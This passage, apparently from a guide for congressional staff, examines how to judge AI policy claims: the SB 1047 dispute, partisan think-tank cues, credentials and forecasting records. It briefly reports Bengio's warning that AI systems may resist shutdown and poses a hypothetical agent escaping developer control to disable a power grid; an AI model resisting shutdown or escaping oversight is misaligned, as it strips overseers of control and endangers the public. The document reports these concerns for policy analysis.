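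A narrower version of the claim was defensible. Andreessen Horowitz had said that a developer could be jailed for perjury for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new state agency, which is right if "misrepresenting" means lying. The California Legislature's official digest, printed with an early version of the bill, also described the bill as "expanding the scope of the crime of perjury." Wiener called the firm's claims about criminal liability misleading, but he conceded in his own letter that people who intentionally lied to the government would be criminally liable.

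Critics had a better argument about what officers would have to swear to. In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*, Lengerich accepted applying perjury to statements about the past but not to estimates of future risk from a general-purpose technology. In an August 2 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) added that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable danger, which would make the certificates less informative. An honest estimate that turns out wrong isn't perjury, but an officer might reasonably worry about having to prove it was honest. Lengerich's objection was arguable, and Andreessen Horowitz's claim about the certificates was a forecast.

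Wiener then removed the perjury clause. The campaign for the bill announced the change in Safe and Secure AI's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), has only civil penalties. Any warning about perjury in September was therefore out of date.

Opponents also said the bill would end open models. Y Combinator warned that the "kill switch" and testing rules "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development," since nobody can switch off a model that others have downloaded. According to the June analysis, open-source developers could "rest easy" because companies would need to shut down only models they controlled. Wiener said the same in his July letter.

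Under the bill's June text, a full shutdown meant stopping three things: the training of a covered model, "a covered model" itself, and all "covered model derivatives controlled by a developer." Andreessen Horowitz argued that because "controlled by a developer" applied only to derivatives, companies would need a switch for every covered model, wherever it was. A good reply was that the bill counted an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the limit also applied to downloaded copies. Both readings were arguable until the final version changed the second item to "a covered model controlled by a developer."

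Even after that fix, companies might stop publishing open models if they remained responsible for what other people turned them into. Committee staff took this concern seriously and did a rough calculation. Under the version they were analyzing, the original developer stayed responsible until someone else had retrained the model with 3×10^25 calculations, nearly a third of the minimum for the original training. OpenAI had said that its models' behavior began to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words). Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Staff doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across so much retraining. The final bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, but it kept the threshold. So the bill did not ban open models, but it was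 reasonable to predict that companies would release fewer of them.

Other claims from both camps held up unevenly:

| Claim | The text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Only models that cost over $100 million are covered (Wiener, Assembly committee staff) | The June version also covered models made by very heavy retraining of a covered model, with no dollar minimum; the final bill added one of $10 million | Slightly wrong in June |
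| Anyone who modifies a covered model in any way is subject to the law (Andreessen Horowitz) | The duties fell on whoever did the original training or very heavy retraining | False |
| The state could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred (Wiener) | An imminent threat to public safety was also enough | False |
| The bill creates no licensing system (Wiener, Assembly committee staff) | In June, companies could not have released a covered model from 2028 without a certificate from a state-accredited auditor; the final bill required annual audits instead | Arguable in June |
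| It applies to any developer doing business in California (Wiener) | The definition of a developer does not mention doing business in the state | Arguable |
| "Reasonable assurance" of safety is too vague (Andreessen Horowitz) | The June version said only that it did not mean certainty; the final bill used "reasonable care" | Arguable |
| AI companies will leave California (Andreessen Horowitz); they won't (Wiener) | No text can settle this | Forecasts |

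Some of the errors came from relying on old versions of the bill. A group of House Democrats objected that developers would have to follow testing guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had not yet produced. Safe and Secure AI's *Setting the Record Straight* replied that the bill had no such requirement and that the agency had published guidance in July. Before the June amendments, the bill did require developers to "implement all covered guidance," including the agency's. The amended version asked them only to consider it.

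Mistakes like this spread easily. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely describes how Representative Nancy Pelosi cited the House members when she came out against the bill, and OpenAI then cited both Pelosi and the members in its own letter of opposition. An aide would have learned more by checking one disputed sentence against the bill's current text than by reading all the letters.

### The veto and SB 53

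The bill passed the Senate for the last time by 29 votes to 9, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. By then it no longer contained the perjury clause or the ambiguous shutdown wording. Newsom's stated concern was which models the bill covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). That concern depends partly on whether the most expensive models will be the most dangerous, a forecast no one could have checked by reading the bill more carefully. Committee staff had admitted in June that models above the threshold might prove harmless and that smaller ones might one day be capable of great harm.

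Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which dropped the earlier bill's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk and required the largest developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. The first version passed the Senate 37 to 0 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*, 2025), and Newsom signed the expanded bill that September. Supporters of the earlier bill could see SB 53 as a partial win, while that bill's critics could say they had been right to ask for something narrower.

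People continued to misdescribe SB 1047 after the bill failed. A 2025 news interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, contrasts it with a later California bill by saying that SB 1047 would have made companies liable for "any harms caused by their AI models." The final text would have let the attorney general sue over violations of the bill's own duties, which concerned mass casualties, damage of at least $500 million and harms of similar gravity. Congressional aides working on bills that would override state AI laws will hear many summaries of both California bills, and they can check those summaries against the originals, which are short enough to read.

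### When interested parties reveal the truth

Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz both badly wanted to win, and they still exposed many of the errors in each other's accounts. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, worked out when a decision maker can expect opponents to do this. In their model, interested parties can withhold information but can't get away with lying, because the decision maker can verify whatever they report.

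Suppose a company has tested its model and received a safety score of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, each equally likely. The company wants an aide to think the score is high, and it can show the result or withhold it but can't forge one. If the aide assumes that silent companies have an average score of 2, companies with a 3 or 4 will show theirs. The companies still silent then have a 0, 1 or 2, which average 1, so a company with a 2 does better by showing its score. That leaves 0 and 1, and a company with a 1 gains by showing its score too. Only a company with a 0 has no reason to speak. A skeptical aide can skip these steps by assuming from the start that any company that withholds its score has a 0.

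This works only if the aide knows that the test exists, understands the score and knows which way the company wants to push her. Milgrom and Roberts found that a listener like that may not need rival parties to compete. A less informed listener can't generally rely on competition to bring out everything that matters, although competition helps much more when the parties' interests are strongly opposed.

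A generalist aide usually knows less than the experts she hears from. She often doesn't know which tests a company has run, so she can't notice that one is missing, but a determined opponent may tell her. Competition between the two sides helped settle what SB 1047 required, because they wanted opposite outcomes and anyone could look up the section they cited. It helped much less with whether companies would leave California, because it produced two confident forecasts that nobody could verify.

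The reasoning about scores fails when a listener can't verify a claim, because any company can announce a 4, even one with a 0. The aide then learns nothing from an announcement or from silence. Economists call such statements cheap talk, and what an aide can still learn from them depends on the speaker's interests. The black box claim was verifiable, but it had much the same effect as cheap talk on any reader who didn't check it.

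Treating silence as bad news can also be unfair. A company may never have run the test, or it may have a sound security reason for not sharing the result, in which case the aide should ask whether an independent evaluator has seen it. Most requests are less sensitive, such as asking for a section number and version date or the title of a paper, and an advocate with a good claim can usually answer in one email. If no answer comes, the claim may still be true, but it shouldn't go into the member's memo as a fact.

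## Reading the political side of a source

An aide who can't check a claim before her memo is due can still ask which political side it comes from. Political scientists call this relying on a source cue, or judging information by who supplies it rather than by its content. Think tanks, which research and promote policies, make the cue easy to read because many of them lean openly left or right. Democrats and Republicans both take proposals, and often the supporting numbers, from partisan think tanks, according to the Niskanen Center's *How think tanks drive polarization and policy*. The best direct evidence on how congressional staff use the cue comes from Furnas, who ran two experiments and a study of trust as part of the Congressional Capacity Surveys.

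### What the right think tank is worth to a visitor

For an experiment in 2017, Furnas, LaPira and colleagues (2022), in *More than Mere Access*, asked 436 congressional aides to imagine that someone had requested a meeting. They varied three details at random:

- The visitor was a constituent, a donor to the member's campaign, a lobbyist for a large national business or a lobbyist for a national consumer group.
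- The visitor wanted the office to propose a new bill or to stop one under consideration.
- The visitor offered local polling that showed support, or evidence that the proposal would help local jobs. The jobs evidence came from the visitor's own analysis, a center-left think tank or a center-right one.

The request had 32 versions (4 × 2 × 4), and each aide saw one. Aides rated how likely they were to take the meeting, use the information and side with the visitor, and how well the visitor represented opinion in the district or state.

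Of the 436 aides, 306 (70 percent) said they would probably take the meeting. Of those 306, 150 (49 percent) would probably use the information, and 43 of those 150 (29 percent) would probably side with the visitor. So about one in ten of all the aides would probably do all three. Few of the others clearly refused. Among the 150 who would use the information, 93 chose the neutral midpoint on siding with the visitor and only 14 leaned against, which is reasonable because nobody had told them what the bill was about. Six aides said they would probably side with the visitor but probably wouldn't take the meeting, perhaps because they weren't paying attention or thought the meeting unnecessary. On these figures, an AI researcher who has had ten friendly meetings on Capitol Hill would have won over one or two aides.

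The visitor's think tank had no clear effect on whether aides would take the meeting, but it had a large effect on whether they would side with the visitor. The table shows the answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and compares each kind of evidence with local polling.

| Evidence offered | Siding with the visitor: Republican offices | Siding with the visitor: Democratic offices | Visitor seems representative: Republican offices | Visitor seems representative: Democratic offices |
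|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center-right think tank | +5.9 | −12.1 | +11.9 | −2.5 |
| Center-left think tank | −10.7 | +2.5 | −11.4 | +6.9 |
| Visitor's own analysis | −1.6 | −3.5 | −1.6 | 0.0 |

Differences smaller than about four points could easily be due to chance. Furnas concludes that a visitor loses about twice as much by bringing evidence from a mismatched think tank as she gains by bringing it from a matching one. The Republican figures fit that ratio well, but in Democratic offices the loss was nearly five times the gain, which was not distinguishable from zero. Personal offices reacted more strongly than committee and leadership offices, where neither the gain nor the loss was distinguishable from zero. Aides of both parties were also slightly more willing to help stop a bill than to propose one, which gives opponents of any AI bill a small advantage.

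Republican aides rated a visitor with a center-right jobs study as more representative of their constituents than a visitor with a poll of those constituents. Democratic aides did the same for a visitor with a center-left study. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues found that aides tend to assume constituents share the aides' views, which may explain these ratings.

Only 441 of the 8,485 aides invited to take the survey responded (5.2 percent). They closely resembled a random sample of nonrespondents in salary, experience and their bosses' ideology, but just over a third were women, compared with about half of that sample. The researchers had planned to compare all 32 versions, but about 14 aides per version was too few, so they averaged across versions instead.

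The requests also did not concern AI, and they were hypothetical, so aides' answers may not match what their offices do. Aides said they were no more likely to meet a donor than a constituent and less likely to use a donor's information, but in Kalla and Broockman's experiment with real emails, offices offered donors meetings with much more senior people. Aides may be less embarrassed to admit a preference for their own side's think tanks, so those answers are probably more honest, but they are still predictions about a hypothetical visitor.

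### Separating the name from the content

The 2017 experiment couldn't show whether aides objected to the think tank itself or guessed from its politics what kind of bill the visitor wanted. In 2019 Furnas tested the two separately. He asked 317 aides to choose between two short policy reports on lowering prescription drug prices, and then between two on the minimum wage. Each report had a one-sentence summary taking a liberal or conservative position, and the name of one of six real think tanks. Three were conservative (the Heritage Foundation, the American Enterprise Institute and the R Street Institute) and three were liberal (the Center for American Progress, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, and Demos). He paired names and summaries at random, so an aide could see Heritage recommending that the government set drug prices.

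Aides were 22 percentage points more likely to choose a paper when its summary matched their party, and 24 points more likely when its think tank did. These effects were too close to say which was larger, so a paper with an unwelcome conclusion from a friendly think tank did about as well as one with a welcome conclusion from an unfriendly think tank. A matching think tank added 30 points among Democrats and 17 among Republicans, while a matching summary added 21 and 25, although this difference between the parties could be chance. Among the more ideological aides, papers that matched on both gained more than the sum of the two separate effects.

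Some think tanks did not fit the pattern. Republican aides rated the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities well despite its liberal reputation, and Furnas notes that it is known for rigorous work. Aides of both parties rated R Street about equally. But R Street helped promote the survey, so respondents may have liked the think tank more than their colleagues did.

The 2019 survey had a response rate of 5.5 percent. An aide with a real deadline could read more than one sentence of each paper. Most aides also already know their party's line on drug prices and the minimum wage.

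### Whose politics the aide applies

Aides work for elected members, so one would expect them to favor sources that their boss trusts. To test this, Furnas used the 2017 survey, which asked aides how much they trusted several kinds of source. He measured each aide's ideology from five questions about policy and each member's from a standard score. The figures show how much of the variation in trust each one explained:

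| Source | Aide's own ideology | Member's ideology |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning think tanks | 22.9% | 1.1% |
| Right-leaning think tanks | 22.6% | 2.7% |
| University researchers | 15.4% | 1.1% |
| Government Accountability Office | 9.7% | 0.4% |
| Congressional Research Service | 8.3% | 1.1% |
| Congressional Budget Office | 8.3% | 1.1% |

These percentages probably exaggerate the gap. Aides mostly work for members on their own side, so their ideologies overlap, and the percentages depend on whether the overlap is attributed to the aide or the member. When Furnas put both measures on the same scale in a regression, the aide's views mattered more for five of the six sources, by a factor of about 1.5 to 10. The member's views mattered somewhat more for right-leaning think tanks. He also found that aides to conservative members used right-leaning think tanks more, whatever the aides themselves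 believed.

Still, an aide's own politics clearly affects whom she believes, even after accounting for her boss's. Within each party, aides' ideology matched their bosses' fairly weakly (a rank correlation of 0.26 among Republicans and 0.34 among Democrats, where 1 is a perfect match). A member with no settled view on AI may therefore get the aide's view of which experts are credible, without either of them noticing.

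### Shortcut or bias

The source cue can be a sensible shortcut. *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), by Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins, argues that a speaker persuades only if the listener thinks the speaker knows the answer and can be trusted to share it, usually because the two want the same outcome. When their interests differ, the listener may still have reason to trust the speaker if there is a real chance that someone will check the claim, a penalty for lying, or a need to spend money or effort to make the claim. But a persuaded listener can still be wrong, because she learns something only if the speaker actually knows the answer and has a reason to be truthful.

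On this account, a think tank's politics are useful only as far as they reveal its knowledge or its interests. On the minimum wage they reveal quite a lot, because much of the dispute is about how to weigh higher pay against lost jobs. An aide who shares Heritage's priorities can expect to agree with many of its conclusions if she does the reading herself. She can also reasonably use Heritage's name to fill in what a one-sentence summary leaves out.

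Lawmakers also seem to pay attention to a source's interests. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four field experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures, which found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' public positions. The same expertise did influence legislators when a legislative staffer provided it, probably because they trusted the staffer's motives more. These experiments are stronger evidence than a survey because they measured what legislators did, not what they said they would do.

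Furnas thinks at least part of the pattern among aides comes from motivated reasoning rather than deliberate choice. He argues that an aide who knowingly favored her own side would hold back when her boss was at risk of losing the next election, because she would lose her job too. But the results looked the same whether he included aides to members in competitive seats or left them out. Only 66 aides worked for such members, so he could easily have missed a difference. He also expected the name on a white paper to outweigh its content if aides were defending a political identity, but it didn't.

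The representativeness answers are better evidence of bias, because a study of jobs doesn't measure what voters think, and a careful listener would have no reason to prefer it to a poll on that question. Both explanations are probably right some of the time. An aide can test which applies to her by imagining the same paper with the other side's logo and asking what she would then want to check.

Whichever explanation is right, a source's political side is more useful for making value judgements than for settling facts. An aide can use it to judge whether her boss will probably like a bill, but not whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

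### What the cue is worth on AI risk

A source's political side is a poor guide even to its opinion on AI risk, because both left and right are divided on the issue. A visitor from the left might agree with Sanders, who wants to pause advanced AI, or with Wimbish and Dayen, who called congressional Democrats hysterical about it. A visitor from the right might agree with Hawley, who wants mandatory testing before release, or with Trump, who calls an AI takeover a hoax. Staff also have to judge separately whether a source knows the subject, since a think tank with excellent tax economists may have nobody who has tested a frontier model.

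An aide learns more from a group's position when it is surprising. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a think tank that dislikes regulation would call the danger of AI exaggerated 95 times in 100 if it were exaggerated and 80 times in 100 if it were not. An aide who starts at 50–50 and hears the think tank dismiss the danger should move only to about 54 percent in favor of "exaggerated." If the think tank instead warns that the danger is serious, she should move to 80 percent in favor of "serious," because it would issue that warning 20 times in 100 if the danger were real and only 5 times if it were not. The ratio between those last two numbers, here four to one, is called the likelihood ratio, and it measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For the same reason, a Republican aide learns more from a free-market group that warns about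 AI than from one that dismisses the danger, and a Democratic aide learns more when a group that usually wants tougher rules for technology companies says a safety bill is unnecessary.

The parties may not stay divided internally for long. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed between 2019 and 2022. Those early laws won support from both parties, partly because neither party yet had a position on AI. The researchers describe four triggers that can make a new subject partisan:

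- **How people define the problem.** Advocates can present AI as a matter of competition with China or of civil rights, and each framing appeals to a different party.
- **Which policy tool they propose.** Senator Cruz's quarrel with the AI Safety Board bill was over the board's power.
- **Who speaks for it.** Civil rights groups and technology executives each put off some of the legislators they need. Academics had credibility with both parties.
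- **Which existing policy area it joins.** AI in policing inherits the old arguments about policing.

Advocates can exploit the last trigger by attaching AI to whichever policy area will bring the least political opposition, which Jacobson and colleagues call subsystem shopping. Republicans might resist a testing requirement less if it were presented as a national security measure than as consumer protection, even if the tests were identical. The researchers think opportunities for cooperation have narrowed as AI has become tied to subjects already identified with one party, lobbying has become better organized, and legislators have moved from mild measures to stronger ones.

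Only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted answered the survey, which was conducted before ChatGPT existed. Academics may also have less cross-party appeal in Congress, where Furnas found that conservative aides trusted university researchers less than liberal aides did. Guesses about what each party will favor can also be wrong. Jacobson and colleagues cite research in which Democrats trusted the police less than Republicans did but were more willing to support police use of AI for controversial purposes such as predicting crime.

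If the parties settle on opposing positions, a visitor's political side will better predict what the visitor says about AI, but it will be no better at showing whether the claim is true. The mix of visitors will probably change too. LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relies more on party-aligned think tanks* presents data showing that committees hear more testimony from party-aligned think tanks on the issues that divide the parties most. An aide who starts to feel that one view of AI risk is "ours" could check whether new evidence has appeared since she last thought about it, or only a new party position.

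### One message through two messengers

Because aides trust their own side's think tanks, a lobbyist can win more support by matching the think tank to the office, without changing the proposal. On the 2017 estimates, aides' willingness to side with a lobbyist is about 15 to 17 points higher if she takes a center-right study to Republican offices and a center-left study to Democratic ones than if she swapped the studies. Furnas mentions anecdotal evidence that business lobbyists already advise clients to fund research by a trusted think tank that supports their position. A client with enough money could fund a think tank on each side.

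Suppose an industry group wants federal law to override state AI rules. A free-market institute publishes a paper on what it costs startups to follow fifty sets of rules. A progressive one publishes a paper on how patchy state laws leave some workers unprotected. Both recommend a single national standard and rely on the same consultant's cost estimate. Safety advocates could also tailor papers to each party, with one about Chinese spies stealing AI models for Republicans and one about unaccountable corporations for Democrats.

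An aide who sees only one of the papers thinks her own side has looked into the matter. Seeing both could mislead her more, because agreement between left and right is surprising and seems to deserve weight. But if the group could have found someone on each side to make the claim whether or not it was true, the two papers are not evidence for it and should not change her mind.

The easiest way for an aide to find out whether papers given to each party share a source is to trade handouts with an aide in the other party. Signs of a shared source include the same unusual statistic, the same proposed bill language, or publication within a few days of each other. The most useful step is to trace the main number in each paper back to its origin. If both numbers come from one estimate, the aide has one piece of evidence, even if several organizations published it.

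Nonprofit think tanks also list their directors in annual tax filings. Furnas used these filings to map 277 Washington research organizations between 2008 and 2015, and found that 234 of their 9,469 directors had served on more than one board. Working on the same issues explained the connections better than sharing an ideology did. A shared director is therefore a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a coordinated campaign.

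The aide can then ask each group when it began working on the subject, who suggested the paper, and where it disagrees with the other group. Organizations that reached the same conclusion separately usually disagree about something, such as the size of the problem or the best remedy. If either group answers the last question vaguely, she should be less confident that the two opinions are independent.

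Many alliances between left and right are genuine, including the one between Hawley and Blumenthal on AI testing. Members of a genuine alliance tend to mention it early in a meeting because it helps them sell the bill. If an aide discovers an alliance on her own, she should ask why nobody mentioned it.

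## Reading credentials and track records

An aide learns little about a source's knowledge of AI from its politics, so she also has to look at its qualifications and past performance. Philosophers have asked which signs of expertise a lay person can reasonably use, and forecasting researchers have tested one of those signs on AI.

### Two checklists

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that might justify a novice in trusting one expert over another:

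- the arguments each expert gives, and how well each answers the other
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what people who know the field think of them, including the degrees and jobs those people have given them
- their interests and biases
- their past record of being right

Much of an expert's argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning a novice can't tell whether it is true. An aide can still notice that one expert keeps answering objections while the other never does, which is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that a well-coached speaker can fake this with polish. He is also cautious about credentials. A degree shows that established people in a field think the holder has mastered its basic methods and facts, so if the whole field has a bias, its graduates probably have it too.

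Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, proposes four tests: expertise, honesty, responsibility and consensus. She ranks expertise from the general public, through scientists in other fields, to active researchers in the field and then its leaders. Honest experts don't fabricate data or keep misrepresenting their opponents. Responsible ones submit work to peer review, share data and respond to criticism. A listener needs no biology to recognize her example of irresponsibility, a man who says no fossils link one species to another, hears a paleontologist describe a series of them leading to whales, and repeats his claim without responding.

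Anderson thinks anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily apply these tests, and she demonstrates them on global warming. Critics reply that it takes something closer to doctoral training to judge from the research literature whether a consensus exists. Climate change was also a fairly easy case, with a large published literature and broad agreement. Anderson advises lay people to suspend judgment where there is no consensus, but the legislator an aide works for still has to vote.

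In ten minutes, an aide can apply about half the items on the two lists. Google Scholar shows what a visitor has published on and how recently, which is enough to place the visitor on Anderson's ladder. A news search may turn up past misstatements. If she searched for Martin Casado, she would find the claim that researchers had solved the black box problem, which he later admitted was untrue. She can test responsiveness in the meeting by raising the best objection she has heard and checking whether the reply addresses it. Interests and consensus take longer to judge, and few visitors can produce a track record.

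### Expertise in what?

Anderson's ladder works only if the aide knows which field she is ranking people in, and AI risk spans several. Suppose a witness says that an AI agent could escape its developer's control and shut down a regional power grid. People who build models can judge whether an agent might pursue aims its developer didn't intend. Security specialists can judge whether it could break into a utility. Accident investigators from aviation or nuclear power will know more about whether operators would notice in time, and a practiced forecaster may be best at combining these judgments into a probability. The witness may be an expert on one of these questions and an intelligent amateur on the others.

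The top rungs of the ladder depend on citations, grants and prizes, which in AI go mostly to people who make models more capable. Company researchers may also be unable to publish what they learn from unreleased systems. A professor with thousands of citations can therefore rank above an engineer who has spent the past month testing the newest model, even on the question of what that model can do.

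### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI models. Hinton also shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. At the end of 2024, he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent. Bengio, who chairs an international review of research on AI safety, warns that systems with their own goals may resist being shut down. LeCun told the Wall Street Journal in 2024 that such fears were "complete B.S."

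They disagree partly about the technology. LeCun has argued that language models lack an understanding of the physical world and can't really plan, so dangerous systems would have to come from a later design, whose makers could build in safe objectives. Hinton thinks there are few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and doubts that people will manage it. The award can't help an aide choose between them, because all three have it. It shows that they understand how neural networks learn. That knowledge is more relevant to LeCun's claim about the limits of language models than to whether people could keep control of a more intelligent system.

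Bengio's work on the review is a more relevant credential. Goldman separates knowing the answers in a field from knowing the evidence and what other researchers make of it. Chairing the review is good reason to think Bengio has the second kind of knowledge, though he could still weigh the evidence badly.

The distinction tends to disappear when politicians cite credentials. On February 25, 2026, a senator who was planning a bill to ban new AI data centers told the Senate that many experts, including "the godfather of AI, Dr. Geoffrey Hinton," saw "a real chance" of humans losing control (Congressional Record, 2026). The senator gave no probability. The senator's reason was that AI is moving fast and its makers don't fully understand how it reaches decisions. Both points are true, but LeCun knows them too. Journalists have also called Bengio and LeCun godfathers of AI, so a senator on the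 other side could have cited LeCun in the same way.

### Scoring a forecaster

Highly respected analysts of the Cold War also disagreed fundamentally about how it was going. The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed this in the 1980s and wondered what the word "expert" meant if that was possible (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He went on to collect and score experts' forecasts over many years.

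Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because a claim that only experts can judge today may become one that anybody can check later. His example is a solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130. Few people can say now whether it will happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it does. A person whose predictions are repeatedly right must have some method that others lack, even if the novice never learns what it is. He concedes that novices can only occasionally find out the records of the experts they are judging.

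Researchers usually score probability forecasts with the Brier score. For each question, they take the probability the forecaster gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average over all the questions, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who answers 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. Here are two invented experts, Adams and Brook:

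| Event within the year | Happened? | Adams | Penalty | Brook | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes a hard mathematics test | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Thieves steal a leading company's model | No | 80% | 0.64 | 30% | 0.09 |
| An AI-run cyberattack causes a national blackout | No | 70% | 0.49 | 20% | 0.04 |
| AI passes a hard programming test | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.09 |
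| **Brier score** | | | **0.29** | | **0.10** |

Brook did much better, although Adams was more confident about both events that happened. Adams would have scored better by answering 50 percent every time.

Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70 percent likely, saying 70 percent gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 100 percent raises the penalty to 0.30. But four questions are far too few to rank anyone, and scores are comparable only when people answered the same questions, since some questions are easier than others.

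### How the forecasts from 2022 turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records on questions such as elections and wars. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had come due. Four of them concerned AI's results on tests. Here is how likely each group had thought the results that AI achieved:

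| Test | Experts in the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. The same general improvement in models lies behind all four misses, so they look more like one large mistake about the speed of progress than four separate ones. The forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, expecting clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was.

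Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than an educated sample of the public. Individually, they did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat the trend rule. An aide who hears a confident forecast about AI might therefore first ask where the current trend leads and why the speaker expects a departure from it.

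More recent forecasts also mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open mathematics problem was about 2054, but by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important ones.

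Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was about right on two tests, fairly close on two more, and 20 points too low on cybersecurity.

### From test scores to disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute hoped its 2022 tournament would show whose views on long-term danger deserved more trust, but accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of catastrophic risk. Neither people who are worried about catastrophic risk nor those who aren't can yet claim that the better forecasters agree with them. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030.

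Forecasts of rare events are hard to score even in principle. Suppose one expert gives a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 1 percent. If no catastrophe happens by then, both have excellent Brier scores, 0.01 and 0.0001. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 to 0.90 in favor of the second expert, so an aide who began at 50–50 should move only to about 52 percent in that expert's favor. A catastrophe would be much stronger evidence for the first expert, but it would come too late to help her.

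Forecasting an AI system's test score takes different knowledge from forecasting a disaster, which depends on attackers, safeguards and how governments react to early warnings. The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) asks experts, superforecasters and the public about both. In the round described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters put it at 70 percent and the public at 35.

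The panel also estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The median expert estimate was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly until 2030, and 10 percent if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by then.

So forecasting records on AI progress have some use for judging risk. Someone who dismisses the danger because AI is improving slowly is relying on the kind of forecast that has done badly. An aide should give the slow scenario less weight than she would have in 2022, but this isn't a reason to adopt the 10 percent figure, since doing well on a mathematics test is a long way from matching people at everything. The record counts much less against a skeptic who expects rapid progress and thinks people will handle it.

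Aides can now ask AI systems for forecasts, too. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), the best systems match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions but have underestimated AI progress. About a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if one party wins an election. Legislators usually ask conditional questions, because they want to know how much the risk would fall if a bill passed.

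### Faking expertise

A real credential from another field is the easiest kind to misuse. A Nobel laureate in chemistry or a retired general may have sensible views about AI, but the prize or rank isn't evidence of that. The aide can ask, "Which part of your own work bears on this claim?" and then, "When did you last work with a current model?" People with relevant experience usually answer with a project and a date. The same questions apply to a famous computer scientist who makes claims about biology or economics.

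Vague predictions are harder to catch because they sound modest. "A real chance" of losing control could mean 1 percent or 50, and "these fears are overblown" is just as hard to prove wrong. An aide can ask for a number, a deadline and an event that would show the speaker was mistaken. Wording matters even when people try to be precise. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 50 percent chance that a major government would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them. Without the exact question in writing, a forecaster could have claimed the ban as a success or explained it away.

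A record that lists only successes can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Adams could tell an aide that she gave 90 and 95 percent to the year's two AI breakthroughs, while Brook gave them only 60 and 70. If the aide sees only those two questions, Adams looks much better than Brook. Luck can also produce impressive records. If 1,000 people guess at random on five yes-or-no questions, about 31 will get all five right, and they are the ones most likely to mention it.

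Outsiders can also bias a record through the forecasts they choose to grade. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it describes as the loudest public predictions. Only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 had come true, and Hinton's forecast that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete was among the misses. On that list, AI forecasters appear to greatly overestimate progress, whereas in the 2022 tournament they appear to underestimate it. A fixed set of questions given to everyone is a fairer test of forecasters than a selection of their boldest public claims.

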